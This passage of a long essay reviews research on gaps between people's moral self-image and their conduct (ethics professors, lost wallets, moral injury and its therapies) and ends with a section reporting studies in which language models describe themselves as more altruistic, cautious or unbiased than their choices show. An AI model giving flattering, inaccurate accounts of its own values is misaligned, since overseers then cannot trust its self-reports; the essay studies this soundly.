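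In a final study, Pu and colleagues had 344 people with a strong moral identity recall and analyze their past immoral behavior. Some aimed to improve themselves, some aimed to think well of themselves, and some had neither aim. Each person then took between 0 and 15 yuan, either for themselves or for another person, and the rest went to charity. People in the last two groups took more for themselves than for others, while those trying to improve took about the same amount for both.

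This suggests that recalling one's lapses is not enough and that people's aim in recalling them matters, which fits the mixed results of induced hypocrisy. But this is a single study, and people may take less money for a stranger than for themselves only because they care less about strangers, not because they apply a different moral rule. Everyone in the study also had a strong moral identity, so it can't show whether the self-improvement exercise would work on people who care less about being moral.

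### What other people see

Moral identity correlates at 0.25 with other people's reports, so friends, parents and colleagues seem to notice some of the difference between people who care about morality and people who don't. But their ratings tend to be generous, which makes them less useful for finding out whether someone's self-image is too high.

*Moral Identity as Moral Ideal Self* compares what adolescents wanted to be like with how their parents described them. Among 510 pupils aged 10 to 18, parents described those with a stronger moral ideal as more altruistic and less aggressive, even after the researchers controlled for internalization. The researchers also asked parents about cheating but did not report a similar link. One possible reason is that parents see how their children treat siblings but rarely see whether they copy homework.

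Other people's reports also depend partly on what the person has told them. Marta's new hires would probably rate her honesty highly, because they have heard her talk about trust but never seen her expense claims.

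## Observation of conduct in daily life

In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied cheating that parents rarely see by giving thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat that seemed safe. For example, they secretly recorded children's test answers and then let the children mark their own tests. Children could also pocket coins, exaggerate their results in athletic contests, and lie about their conduct in a questionnaire.

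### Whether people are honest in general

Hartshorne and May (1928–1930) found that a child who cheated on a test might well not steal coins when given the chance. Correlations between honesty tests in different settings were typically only about 0.2. They concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. If so, it is hard to say whether someone's moral self-image is too high, because a person who thinks "I'm honest" may have no general level of honesty to overestimate.

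Later reanalyses found more consistency. *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963) argued for an underlying tendency towards honesty, though not for dividing children into honest and dishonest ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how little a single act reveals. If tests correlate with each other at *r* on average, the total score on *k* tests should correlate with the total on *k* similar tests at

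*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single tests correlate with each other at *r* = 0.2, the totals from two sets of five tests correlate at 0.56, and the totals from two sets of ten at 0.71. So Marta's taxi claim is a poor guide to whether she would return a lost wallet, but we could predict her conduct in ten new situations fairly well from her conduct in ten varied earlier ones.

### Professors of ethics

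If years of moral reflection close the gap between moral views and conduct, it should be smallest among people who reflect on morality for a living. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 573 American professors (198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 from other departments). They asked how good or bad various acts were, and then what the professors did themselves. They could check some answers against voting records, a membership list, and replies to three emails they had sent while posing as students.

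| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call regularly eating the meat of mammals bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Say they ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Call giving 10% of income to charity good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Share of income they say they gave (donors only) | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Call regular voting good | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Votes per year in state records (everyone invited to the survey) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
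| Call not consistently answering student emails bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Say they answer at least 95% of them | 82% | 83% | 87% |
| Test emails answered, out of three | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists had the strictest views on meat and charity, but their conduct was much like everyone else's. More of them said they ate no mammal meat (27 percent, compared with 13 percent of professors outside philosophy), but the groups differed little in their answers about their last evening meal, a question that is harder to answer inaccurately. Among women philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81 percent called eating meat bad, yet 38 percent had eaten it the evening before, about the same as the 37 percent of everyone else who had. There were fewer than thirty of these women, so their figures could easily be off.

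The only direct test of generosity was weak. Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity if they completed the survey. Ethicists responded at the same rate with and without the offer (59 percent), while the response rate of other philosophers rose from 59 to 67 percent.

A professor who says eating meat is bad but admits she ate steak last night is inconsistent, but she may have an accurate picture of herself. The test emails are better evidence of a gap between self-image and conduct. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had certainly received all three test messages, only 31 percent answered all three. Someone who answered 95 percent of such emails would answer all three about 86 percent of the time. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes the researchers as reporting that professors who claimed to answer at least 98 percent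 of student emails answered 64.3 percent on average.

The claims also did little to show which professors were more responsive than others. Across all the professors, the correlation between claimed and measured responsiveness was 0.14. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because three emails are a noisy measure and about half of the professors claimed a perfect record. Some professors also said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognized, which would excuse part of the shortfall.

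Professors' moral views were more closely related to their reported conduct than to their actual conduct. The correlation between their view of unanswered emails and their claimed response rate was 0.26, and 0.38 among ethicists. Those who thought it bad to leave emails unanswered replied to 63 percent of the test messages, compared with 61 percent for the rest. Professors could have checked their sent mail, but they may have estimated their conduct partly by assuming that they live up to their standards, as some participants in the memory experiments may have done.

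Ethicists were no more accurate than other philosophers in the rest of the survey. Among respondents missing from the American Philosophical Association's membership list, 44 percent of ethicists and 39 percent of other philosophers said they belonged to it. Schwitzgebel and Rust also counted suspicious answers, such as claiming to eat meat only once a week but having eaten it the night before. Philosophers who gave two or more such answers condemned survey dishonesty slightly more strongly than the rest did. An honest person could give a suspicious answer by coincidence, so such answers don't identify individual liars.

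### What reflection might be doing

Professors described their own voting accurately. Almost everyone who claimed to have voted in the 2008 presidential election had done so, and those with complete records had voted slightly more often since 2000 than they remembered. Ethicists' views on voting matched their conduct more closely than other professors' views did. The correlation between how good professors thought voting was and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors in other fields.

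Ethicists didn't vote more often than the other professors, and their voting rates were no more spread out, which counts against the idea that reflection made them live by their values. Schwitzgebel and Rust think the simplest explanation is that professors vote or stay at home for reasons unrelated to philosophy, and that ethicists then adjust their view of voting to fit. That would close the gap between their views and their conduct by moving the standard, as some people did in front of the mirror.

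The explanation doesn't generalize. On charity, ethicists' standards correlated least of the three groups' with what they said they gave (0.33, compared with 0.62 for professors outside philosophy). When Schwitzgebel and Rust averaged over all the issues, the groups were about equally consistent. They concluded that, pending further evidence, it is probably right to reject the view that ethicists behave better on average than other professors.

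The comparison doesn't show that reflection has no effect, because ethicists may differ from their colleagues in more than how much they think about morality. If people with weaker moral feelings are drawn to ethics, reflection might have raised their conduct to the average. Ethicists may also reflect mostly on matters far from their own conduct. *Why do ethicists eat their greens?* (2020) repeated the survey among German-speaking professors and found almost the same results, except that ethicists there were more likely than other professors to be vegetarian.

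An experiment suggests that studying the ethics of eating meat can lead students to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and held a 50-minute discussion. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of meal-plan spending among those who studied meat, with no sign of a rebound in the two months the researchers monitored. Purchase records are better evidence than self-reports, and assigning students to topics avoids the problem that people who choose to become ethicists may already differ from others. But choosing a different lunch is easy, and the students had just been asked to think about that choice, so the result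 may not extend to other conduct.

### Moral acts through the day

For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, they asked participants whether they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of the 13,240 reports they received, 28.9 percent mentioned such an act.

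People reported doing good more often than doing wrong, but they were more than twice as likely to hear about other people's bad deeds as about their good ones. This may help explain why people rate themselves as more moral than average, since much of what they learn about strangers is gossip about wrongdoing. Religious people felt more guilt about their bad deeds and more pride in their good ones than non-religious people did, but the two groups reported doing right and wrong about equally often, so feeling more guilt evidently doesn't have to mean doing wrong less often.

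The researchers also looked for moral licensing. People who had reported a good deed earlier in the day were more likely than average to report a bad one later and less likely to report another good one. Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality* reports changes of about 4 and 5 percent. By contrast, people who had received a kindness were about 11 percent more likely to do good.

These effects are small, as expected from the pooled experiments, but they come from ordinary life rather than from tasks set by a researcher. They could also arise from reporting, since someone who has just told a researcher about helping a neighbor may feel freer to admit snapping at a colleague. A busy day spent with other people would offer more chances for both good and bad acts, but that wouldn't explain why further good deeds became rarer.

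The method also misses the acts that matter most for a stable gap between self-image and conduct, because people could report an immoral act only if they recognized it as immoral. If Marta were signalled an hour after filing her expenses, she would probably choose "none of the above". Hofmann and colleagues didn't ask people at each signal how moral they thought they were, so we can't tell from the reports whether a good deed raised anyone's self-image before a bad one.

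### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) measured what people did rather than how they described their own conduct. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked an employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held money.

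Employees contacted the owner of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with the equivalent of $13.45. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15.

| Money in the wallet | Owners contacted (three countries) |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
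| $94.15 | 72% |

American participants had predicted the reverse, with rates falling from 73 to 55 percent as the sum rose. Academic economists had predicted roughly no change followed by a small drop.

Fear of being caught doesn't seem to explain the result, because security cameras, other people in the room and stricter lost-property laws made little difference to the effect of money. When the researchers collected some of the returned wallets, they found more than 98 percent of the money still inside. In surveys, people didn't expect a larger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

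Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and to what they call theft aversion, a reluctance to see oneself as a thief. The evidence for concern is that removing the key, which only the owner could use, lowered the rate by 9.2 percentage points. The evidence for theft aversion comes from separate surveys, in which people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. The key made no reliable difference to that feeling.

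This fits self-concept maintenance, because keeping $94 is harder to describe as forgetfulness than leaving an empty wallet in a drawer. But Cohn and colleagues say that theories of self-image made no clear prediction in advance about whether higher stakes would make people more or less honest. They also measured how much keeping a wallet would feel like theft by surveying people who imagined having one, not the employees who did. In a University of Zurich press release, Cohn says that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a quick profit, which is a stronger claim than those surveys support. The researchers also counted a wallet as not returned if an employee kept it safely behind the desk for its owner.

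The setting matters, because the Romanian passers-by did the opposite and kept the dropped banknote more often the more it was worth. In the wallet study, a stranger had just trusted employees at work with the wallets. Scientific American notes that the study's findings can't be applied to people who find a wallet in the street. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, suggests that the assistants who handed in the wallets set an example by visibly not keeping them. An employee who would never keep a stranger's wallet might still pad her expenses, as Hartshorne and May would have expected, and count returning the wallet as proof that she is honest.

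### How long a gap lasts

Schwitzgebel and Rust came closest to observing a lasting gap between how people describe their conduct and what they do. They spread their test emails over almost a year, and many of the professors had been teaching for decades. Older professors voted more and objected less to meat, but did not otherwise clearly differ from younger ones in what they reported or did, so nothing suggests that professors' self-descriptions became more accurate with time. But the professors described their email habits only once, and comparing people of different ages is no substitute for following the same people as they age.

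No long-term study has measured both moral self-image and observed conduct in the same people. Researchers could ask several hundred employees every year how honest they are and how many of their expense claims are accurate, and then audit a sample of the claims. They would need to audit at least ten claims per person each year, because one would be too few, just as one test was too few for Hartshorne and May. They would also have to show a randomly chosen half of the employees their own results. If self-ratings stayed high only among employees who hadn't seen their results, the gap between self-image and conduct would be mostly due to ignorance. If self-ratings stayed equally high in both groups while the false claims continued, the gap would be stable. Researchers should also audit the claims of a further group without asking them any questions, because asking people how honest they are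 can change what they do.

Such a study would need employees to consent to audits without knowing which claims the auditors would check. It would also have to link each employee's results to their identity. Schwitzgebel and Rust deliberately stored their data so that they couldn't identify individual professors. This protected the professors, but it also meant that nobody could show them their own reply rates and question them again.

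## Clinical evidence: moral injury

*Moral injury* is lasting distress after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deep moral beliefs. Clinicians see people who did something terrible, or believe they did, and can no longer think well of themselves, whereas nobody in the experiments did anything terrible and most participants still thought fairly well of themselves. When the violation is a person's own, moral injury is close to the opposite of a stable gap, because the person loses their good moral self-image instead of keeping it despite the evidence.

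### From betrayal by leaders to one's own acts

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term "moral injury" in his 1994 book *Achilles in Vietnam*. He had treated Vietnam veterans whose lasting guilt, shame and anger did not fit post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition that can follow a life-threatening event. According to *Moral Injury in Elite Sport*, Shay defined moral injury as the lasting harm done when a person with legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. On this definition the commander does the wrong, so a betrayed soldier may lose his trust in everybody and still think well of himself.

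In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues widened the definition of moral injury to cover committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate one's moral beliefs. Their model of how the injury develops focused on people's own acts. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint might fire on a car that doesn't stop and find that he has killed a family.

1. He has done something that violates a belief he holds deeply, that decent people protect children.
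2. He can't fit the act into his view of himself. Marta can call a false taxi claim an adjustment, but he has no milder name for this.
3. He explains the act by what he is like, not by the bad light or the few seconds he had to decide, and he expects always to be that person.
4. His guilt ("I did something terrible") turns into shame ("I am terrible").
5. He assumes that his family and friends would reject him if they knew, so he avoids them and never finds out whether they would.
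6. He doesn't forgive himself, and he punishes himself by drinking or by ruining whatever is going well. The memory keeps coming back, and each time he condemns himself again.

Step 3, which resembles self-signalling, matters most. But Hartshorne and May's tests of children suggest that what someone does in a few seconds at a checkpoint is poor evidence about their whole character.

Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, calls the 2009 model preliminary and limited because it covered only the aftermath of people's own transgressions. He now favors a theory in which the injury is unrepaired social pain. On this view, soldiers suffer because they have lost, or think they have lost, their place among people who value them. This partly answers *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, which criticizes the 2009 paper for shifting attention from the social relationships Shay emphasized to damage inside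 the individual.

### An event is not an injury

Researchers call events like the one at the checkpoint *potentially* morally injurious because many people go through one without lasting harm. The most widely used questionnaire, the Moral Injury Events Scale, combines the event and the harm in one score. Veterans rate how far they agree that they acted against their own moral code and how far this troubles them, and researchers add the answers together. A veteran who is sure he did wrong but isn't troubled, which is something like a stable gap, can therefore get the same total as one who is less sure but more troubled and may have a moral injury. Many studies nevertheless used the total as a measure of injury.

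On two newer questionnaires, people pick their worst event and then rate their symptoms over the past month. The Moral Injury and Distress Scale has 18 items. Litz, who helped design the other questionnaire and so is not a neutral judge, counts 16 that concern the aftermath of one's own acts, which means the scale may miss people whom others betrayed. The other questionnaire, the 14-item Moral Injury Outcome Scale, was introduced by Litz, Plouffe and colleagues (2022) in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* and is based on about 150 interviews with service members and veterans in five countries. Half of its items concern lost trust in others and half concern shame. One shame item, "I am not the good person I thought I was", directly describes the breakdown of a moral self-image.

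Both newer scales rely on self-reports, and researchers have had little to check them against. De Goede, Boelen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Mapping moral injury* that no clinical interview for moral injury existed before theirs, which is meant to describe a patient's problems rather than diagnose them.

A PTSD diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, but a moral injury doesn't. The PTSD criteria also class self-blame as a distorted belief that treatment can change, whereas a person with a moral injury may be right to blame himself. Depression, unlike moral injury, can occur without any particular event or wrongdoing.

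Moral injury, PTSD and depression are hard to separate in practice. The British clinicians in *Delivering treatment to morally injured UK military personnel and Veterans* thought that moral injury differed from the effects of threat, but the paper notes that guilt and self-blame are also frequent in PTSD that follows a threat. The designers of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale left out anything that overlapped with PTSD or depression. Even so, in a large survey of US veterans, those with moral injury averaged 42 out of 80 on a PTSD checklist and 16 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire, compared with 9 and 4 for those who had been through a morally troubling event without lasting distress.

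Litz concedes that, at best, the existing research describes general distress after a moral harm, though he is confident that moral injury is a separate problem. Some evidence supports him. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* used a survey of 1,232 veterans, health workers and first responders. People who probably had a moral injury had 3.4 times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts and 6.2 times the odds of ever having attempted suicide, after the researchers allowed for other mental health problems. But the survey was done only once, and some attempts may have come before the injury.

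### How common it is

The largest survey to use one of the newer scales is of US veterans. For *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*, Litz, Walker and colleagues questioned a nationally representative sample of 3,002 in November 2023. Of these, 44.7 percent reported an event, in or outside the military, that went against their moral code. Moral injury affected 5.9 percent of the whole sample, and another 4.1 percent had a milder condition that the researchers call moral distress. The survey of 1,232 people in three occupations found almost the same rate of probable moral injury, 6.0 percent.

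Other estimates are far higher or lower. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, a meta-analysis, found "clinically relevant signs" of moral injury in 45 percent of health workers, using a questionnaire designed for health workers. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a Swedish study, found only eight cases among the 504 veterans who reported a morally challenging event on deployment. Health workers and combat veterans seem to be at similar risk when they answer the same questions. In *Prevalence of Moral Injury in Nationally Representative Samples of Combat Veterans*, Maguen found that both were about twice as likely as first responders to screen positive. The 45 percent is therefore probably due more to the questionnaire than to the work.

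Even the 5.9 percent depends on the researchers' cutoff, which counted veterans as injured if they scored at least 31 out of 56. Based on the published averages, that score is about one and a half standard deviations above the mean for veterans in the survey who reported an event. In a bell curve, about 7 percent of people score that far above their group's mean, whether the group as a whole is doing well or badly. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for deciding how many veterans need treatment.

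### Who comes through a transgression without lasting distress

The survey can also show how many people who admit to a serious wrong still suffer from it. Veterans who reported any events said whether the worst was something they had done or failed to do, something they had witnessed, or something that had harmed them directly. The last column is calculated from the survey's weighted percentages, which correct for differences between the sample and the veteran population.

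| Worst event | Veterans | Neither | Moral distress | Moral injury | Moral injury, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own act or failure to act | 186 | 124 (67%) | 27 (15%) | 35 (19%) | 28% |
| Harmed directly by others' acts | 550 | 442 (80%) | 62 (11%) | 46 (8%) | 14% |
| Witnessed | 580 | 522 (90%) | 30 (5%) | 28 (5%) | 8% |

One's own wrongdoing was the most damaging kind of event, but two-thirds of the veterans who named it (57 percent after weighting) had neither moral distress nor moral injury when they answered. These estimates are rough because they come from only 186 people. They also cover a single month, so some of the untroubled veterans may have suffered for years and recovered.

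Only veterans who reported violating their moral code were asked about symptoms, so the survey leaves out those who did something terrible but saw nothing wrong in it. These veterans matter most for the stable gap. The share of all wrongdoers who are untroubled must therefore be higher than the table suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

Some people who recognize a wrong may avoid lasting distress by justifying it. The soldier at the checkpoint might accept that his orders left him no choice. But *The role of measurement in moral injury care* points out that people can feel they have violated their own beliefs even when they followed the rules of engagement or a medical code of ethics.

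People may also identify less with the act. *Toward a dual process model of moral injury and traumatic illness* (Barr, Atuel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people who have been through such an event then see themselves as perpetrator, witness, victim or some mixture of these. In an example from the veteran survey, a service member whose faulty weapon kept him from stopping a suicide bomber could see this as his own failure or as something that happened to him. Moral injury was about twice as common among people who blamed their own act or failure as among those whom others had harmed. However, a man who is already depressed may be more likely to blame himself for the bombing.

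The evidence on self-forgiveness is indirect. Veterans with neither moral distress nor moral injury averaged 3.6 out of 5 for self-compassion, and those with moral injury averaged 2.4. These figures cover all three kinds of event, and low self-compassion may be part of the injury, not its cause. The injured veterans were also younger (46 on average, compared with 61), and 26 percent had never married, compared with 8 percent of the others. They might have had less time to come to terms with the event, or fewer people close to them who knew about it and stayed. Litz and colleagues call for studies that follow people from the event onwards, which could test these possibilities.

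People don't seem to behave better after their moral self-image collapses, whatever the cause. Veterans with moral injury reported more psychological aggression, such as insults, than veterans with neither condition (12.9 compared with 1.9 on a 48-point scale). This is weak evidence about guilt in particular, because many of them had been wronged by others and had not done wrong themselves, and because anger is one of the symptoms. But it fits the simple self-signalling model, in which proof of selfishness worsens conduct, better than it fits moral cleansing.

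### Therapies for guilt

Several therapies try to help patients move from self-condemnation to making amends. In adaptive disclosure, which Litz and others developed for combat veterans, patients imagine confessing to a compassionate person they respect, such as a trusted relative, and then speak that person's reply aloud. For patients who did wrong themselves, the imagined person often expresses alarm and disappointment, then urges them to repair what they can and reminds them of the good they have done. Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy*, found adaptive disclosure no less effective than a standard PTSD treatment.

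Litz, Yeterian and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning*, then tested a version of adaptive disclosure with letter-writing and compassion meditation. They randomly assigned 174 veterans, all with PTSD related to loss or moral injury, to 12 sessions of it or of present-centered therapy, in which patients work on current problems and don't discuss the trauma. On a 30-point scale of difficulty in work, social and family life, the average fell from 20.4 to 9.8 with adaptive disclosure and from 20.3 to 14.0 with present-centered therapy. The researchers classified 57 percent of the adaptive disclosure group and 36 percent of the comparison group as probably recovered in daily functioning, and 15 percent and 3 percent as probably recovered from PTSD.

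The trial has serious limits. The same therapists delivered both treatments and may have put more effort into the one they believed in. The researchers report that the advantage did not last, although average scores on the functioning questions still favored adaptive disclosure six months later (11.2 against 15.7). Only 75 people answered those questions, and more than half of the participants were missing by then. The trial also didn't measure moral injury as an outcome, because no suitable scale existed when the researchers planned it.

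Impact of Killing is a program for veterans who have killed in war or feel responsible for a death, such as medics who could not save someone. Burkman, Gloria and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment for Moral Injury*, describe it as a course in self-forgiveness and moral repair in which veterans write letters and act in line with their values. After a small pilot trial, Maguen, Gloria and colleagues (2026), in *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War*, randomly assigned 100 veterans with PTSD, 98 of them men, to this program or to present-centered therapy.

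Both groups improved. Of the trial's two main outcomes, the Impact of Killing group improved more on the same scale of daily difficulties (*d* = 0.51), but not on a general measure of quality of life. They also reported a larger reduction in PTSD and moral injury symptoms. Angelo (2026), in the university news article *Treating Moral Injury*, adds that the PTSD gains lasted six months, and quotes Maguen on veterans who had spent years withdrawing from people and using drugs because they felt they did not deserve to be happy. In 2025, Litz had written that no trial showed any therapy to be effective for moral injury specifically. This trial provides some evidence that Impact of Killing is, though from a secondary outcome that patients reported themselves.

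Both trials recruited people who were already suffering, so they can't show whether self-forgiveness protects people from it. A trial of another therapy, which targets guilt directly, also suggests caution. Veterans who received it improved more in guilt and PTSD than those in supportive therapy, but their quality of life didn't change.

### Whether justified guilt is a symptom

The main moral objection to the concept of moral injury is that it turns an appropriate response into a medical problem for clinicians to remove. Somebody who has killed a family through carelessness, for example, ought to feel guilty. The concept may also let others escape responsibility. Shay's veterans were angry at leaders who had betrayed them, and therapy for the veterans does nothing about the leaders.

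Moral injury is not an official mental disorder. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association renamed a category in its diagnostic manual from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". Harvard University's *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025) reports this change, which is more modest than the headline suggests. The category belongs to a section on other conditions that may need a clinician's attention, according to Psychiatric Times' *Moral Injuries Make the DSM-5 and Nurses Get a Shout Out*. Litz argues that clinicians can measure and treat moral injury even if it isn't a disease.

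Therapies differ in how they respond to a patient's guilt. Litz and his co-authors contrast "yes–but" therapies, which question whether the patient was really responsible, with adaptive disclosure, a "yes–and" approach in which the therapist accepts that the patient did wrong and asks what he can do now. *Opening a Door to a New Life* reports that a veteran who had finished the self-forgiveness part of Impact of Killing said he was not free of guilt or shame but no longer carried all the weight.

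This answers the objection better for the therapies than for the questionnaires. Agreeing with "I blame myself" raises a person's score whether or not the blame is deserved, and a man who agrees that he is not the good person he thought he was may be describing himself accurately for the first time. Litz's definition addresses this by requiring that the symptoms seriously impair a person's life. But the veteran survey classified people by symptom scores alone, and 18 percent of those it counted as morally injured reported no serious difficulty in any area of life.

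If guilt is valuable because it leads people to repair the harm they did, a good therapy should leave them more likely to repair it. The 2024 trial of adaptive disclosure measured functioning, PTSD, anger, aggression and drinking, but not whether anyone had made amends.

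## Comparing what language models say about their values with what they choose

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, including a great deal in which people describe themselves and defend their values. They then train it further on answers that human raters prefer or that follow a written set of principles. When someone asks the finished model whether it is honest, it produces an answer that this training has made likely, and it can do so without checking any record of its conduct. Marta has her receipts, but a model usually starts a new conversation with no such record unless somebody supplies one. A mismatch between what a model says about itself and what it does is therefore not yet a stable gap.

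Since September 2025, at least seven studies have looked for mismatches between stated values and choices in models that the researchers had not altered. At least five of the studies tested GPT-4o, released in 2024. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Questionnaires against choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard questionnaire about values. Five models came from American companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM 4.5). The questionnaire describes 40 people, and respondents rate how similar they are to each one. The ratings give scores for ten values, including security, tradition, power and benevolence.

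The models and the people then answered multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. In one, a separated mother learns that her son's father is taking the boy to play at his new girlfriend's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. Her four options, each expressing a different value, are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or appeal to the family's traditions.

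The researchers counted how often each value won and compared the counts with the questionnaire scores. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Unlike the correlations in human surveys, these are calculated across the ten values, so they measure whether values that score high on the questionnaire also win often in the choices. With only ten values, the confidence interval for the models runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 if we treat 0.32 as a single correlation, so the study can't show that models are less consistent than people.

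The choices may also be weak evidence of anyone's values. The rate at which each value won was almost the same in all ten models (correlations of 0.99 or higher), and the models' average matched the human average just as closely, although individual people differed widely. The models may share the average person's priorities, but some of the options, which GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote, may also have been better advice than others. An option meant to express power could lose to one meant to express benevolence because it was a bad idea, even if the respondent valued power.

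Altruism is closer to what this research usually means by morality, because one answer is clearly more flattering. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models rated their own altruism on 15 statements, averaging 77.5 percent of the way up the scale. In 17 dilemmas, such as whether to split $10 evenly or keep it all when nobody would know, they chose the unselfish option 65.6 percent of the time. For 18 of the 24 models, the self-rating was more than five points higher than the share of unselfish choices. Grok 4 Fast had the widest gap, with a self-rating of 89 percent and unselfish choices 56 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose slightly more unselfishly than it had described itself (85 percent against 81).

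The average gap of 12 points is weaker evidence of overclaiming than it looks, because the two percentages have different units. A model that rates itself 77.5 percent of the way up a scale need not choose the unselfish option in 77.5 percent of dilemmas, and harder dilemmas would have widened the gap without changing the self-ratings. One dilemma asks whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and waiting may be the better advice. In a pilot study that also offered a balanced option, every model chose that option every time.

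Comparing ranks avoids the problem of units. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to choose the unselfish option more often (*r* = 0.36). With only 24 models, though, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, which includes both zero and the correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and conduct in people.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 18 models, six of which had been through only the first stage of training. Later training made the models' self-descriptions steadier and more flattering, with higher scores for openness and agreeableness and lower ones for neuroticism. The researchers also tested the 12 fully trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant.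 Of those, 52 percent were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave way to a user who disagreed with it.

### Asking about the behavior itself

The questionnaires may be the cause of these failures. Even in people, a general statement like "I see myself as someone who is cautious" predicts specific acts poorly. Some of the same researchers therefore tried statements about the exact task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models both kinds of statement.

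Each model did every task in 54 slightly different set-ups, which varied the instructions and the amount of randomness in its answers. The correlations in the table show whether, for example, a model acted more cautiously in the set-ups where it had stated a more cautious attitude or intention.

| Task | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching confidence to accuracy ("honesty") | 0.67 | 0.53 |
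| Holding to an answer when a user disagrees | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Caution in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Linking names and words without stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In one conversation, the average over the first three rows was 0.40, similar to the link between intentions and behavior in people. None of the general personality traits exceeded 0.07 on those tasks, so the choice of questionnaire matters a lot.

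Most of the agreement disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive link overall between their answers and their behavior. The sharpest drop was on giving way to users, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* attributes it to a change in behavior. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both arrangements, but they behaved differently when their questionnaire answers were no longer in the conversation, because those answers had been working as an instruction. Overseers who question a model and then test it in the same conversation are therefore partly measuring the effect of their own questions.

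The last row of the table looks most like hypocrisy. When models stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, they produced more stereotypes, whether or not the questionnaire was still in the conversation. People who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The "honesty" in the first row is narrower than Marta's, since a model whose confidence perfectly matched its accuracy could still lie.

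*Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman, Nezry and colleagues at Google, 2026) addresses the objection about questionnaires in another way. The researchers reworded items from psychological questionnaires as statements about how a model generally advises users, then built realistic scenarios from the same items. Across 25 models, the models' self-reports still differed from the advice they gave. Models often rated themselves low on impulsiveness but tended to give impulsive advice, such as seizing an opportunity before checking whether the practical arrangements would work.

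Self-reports may be more useful for choosing between models than for predicting what one model will do next. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences in how models described themselves went along with differences in how they behaved. Someone choosing between models needs only this kind of comparison, but someone overseeing a deployed model needs to know how it will act in the next case.

### Reasoning that doesn't carry over

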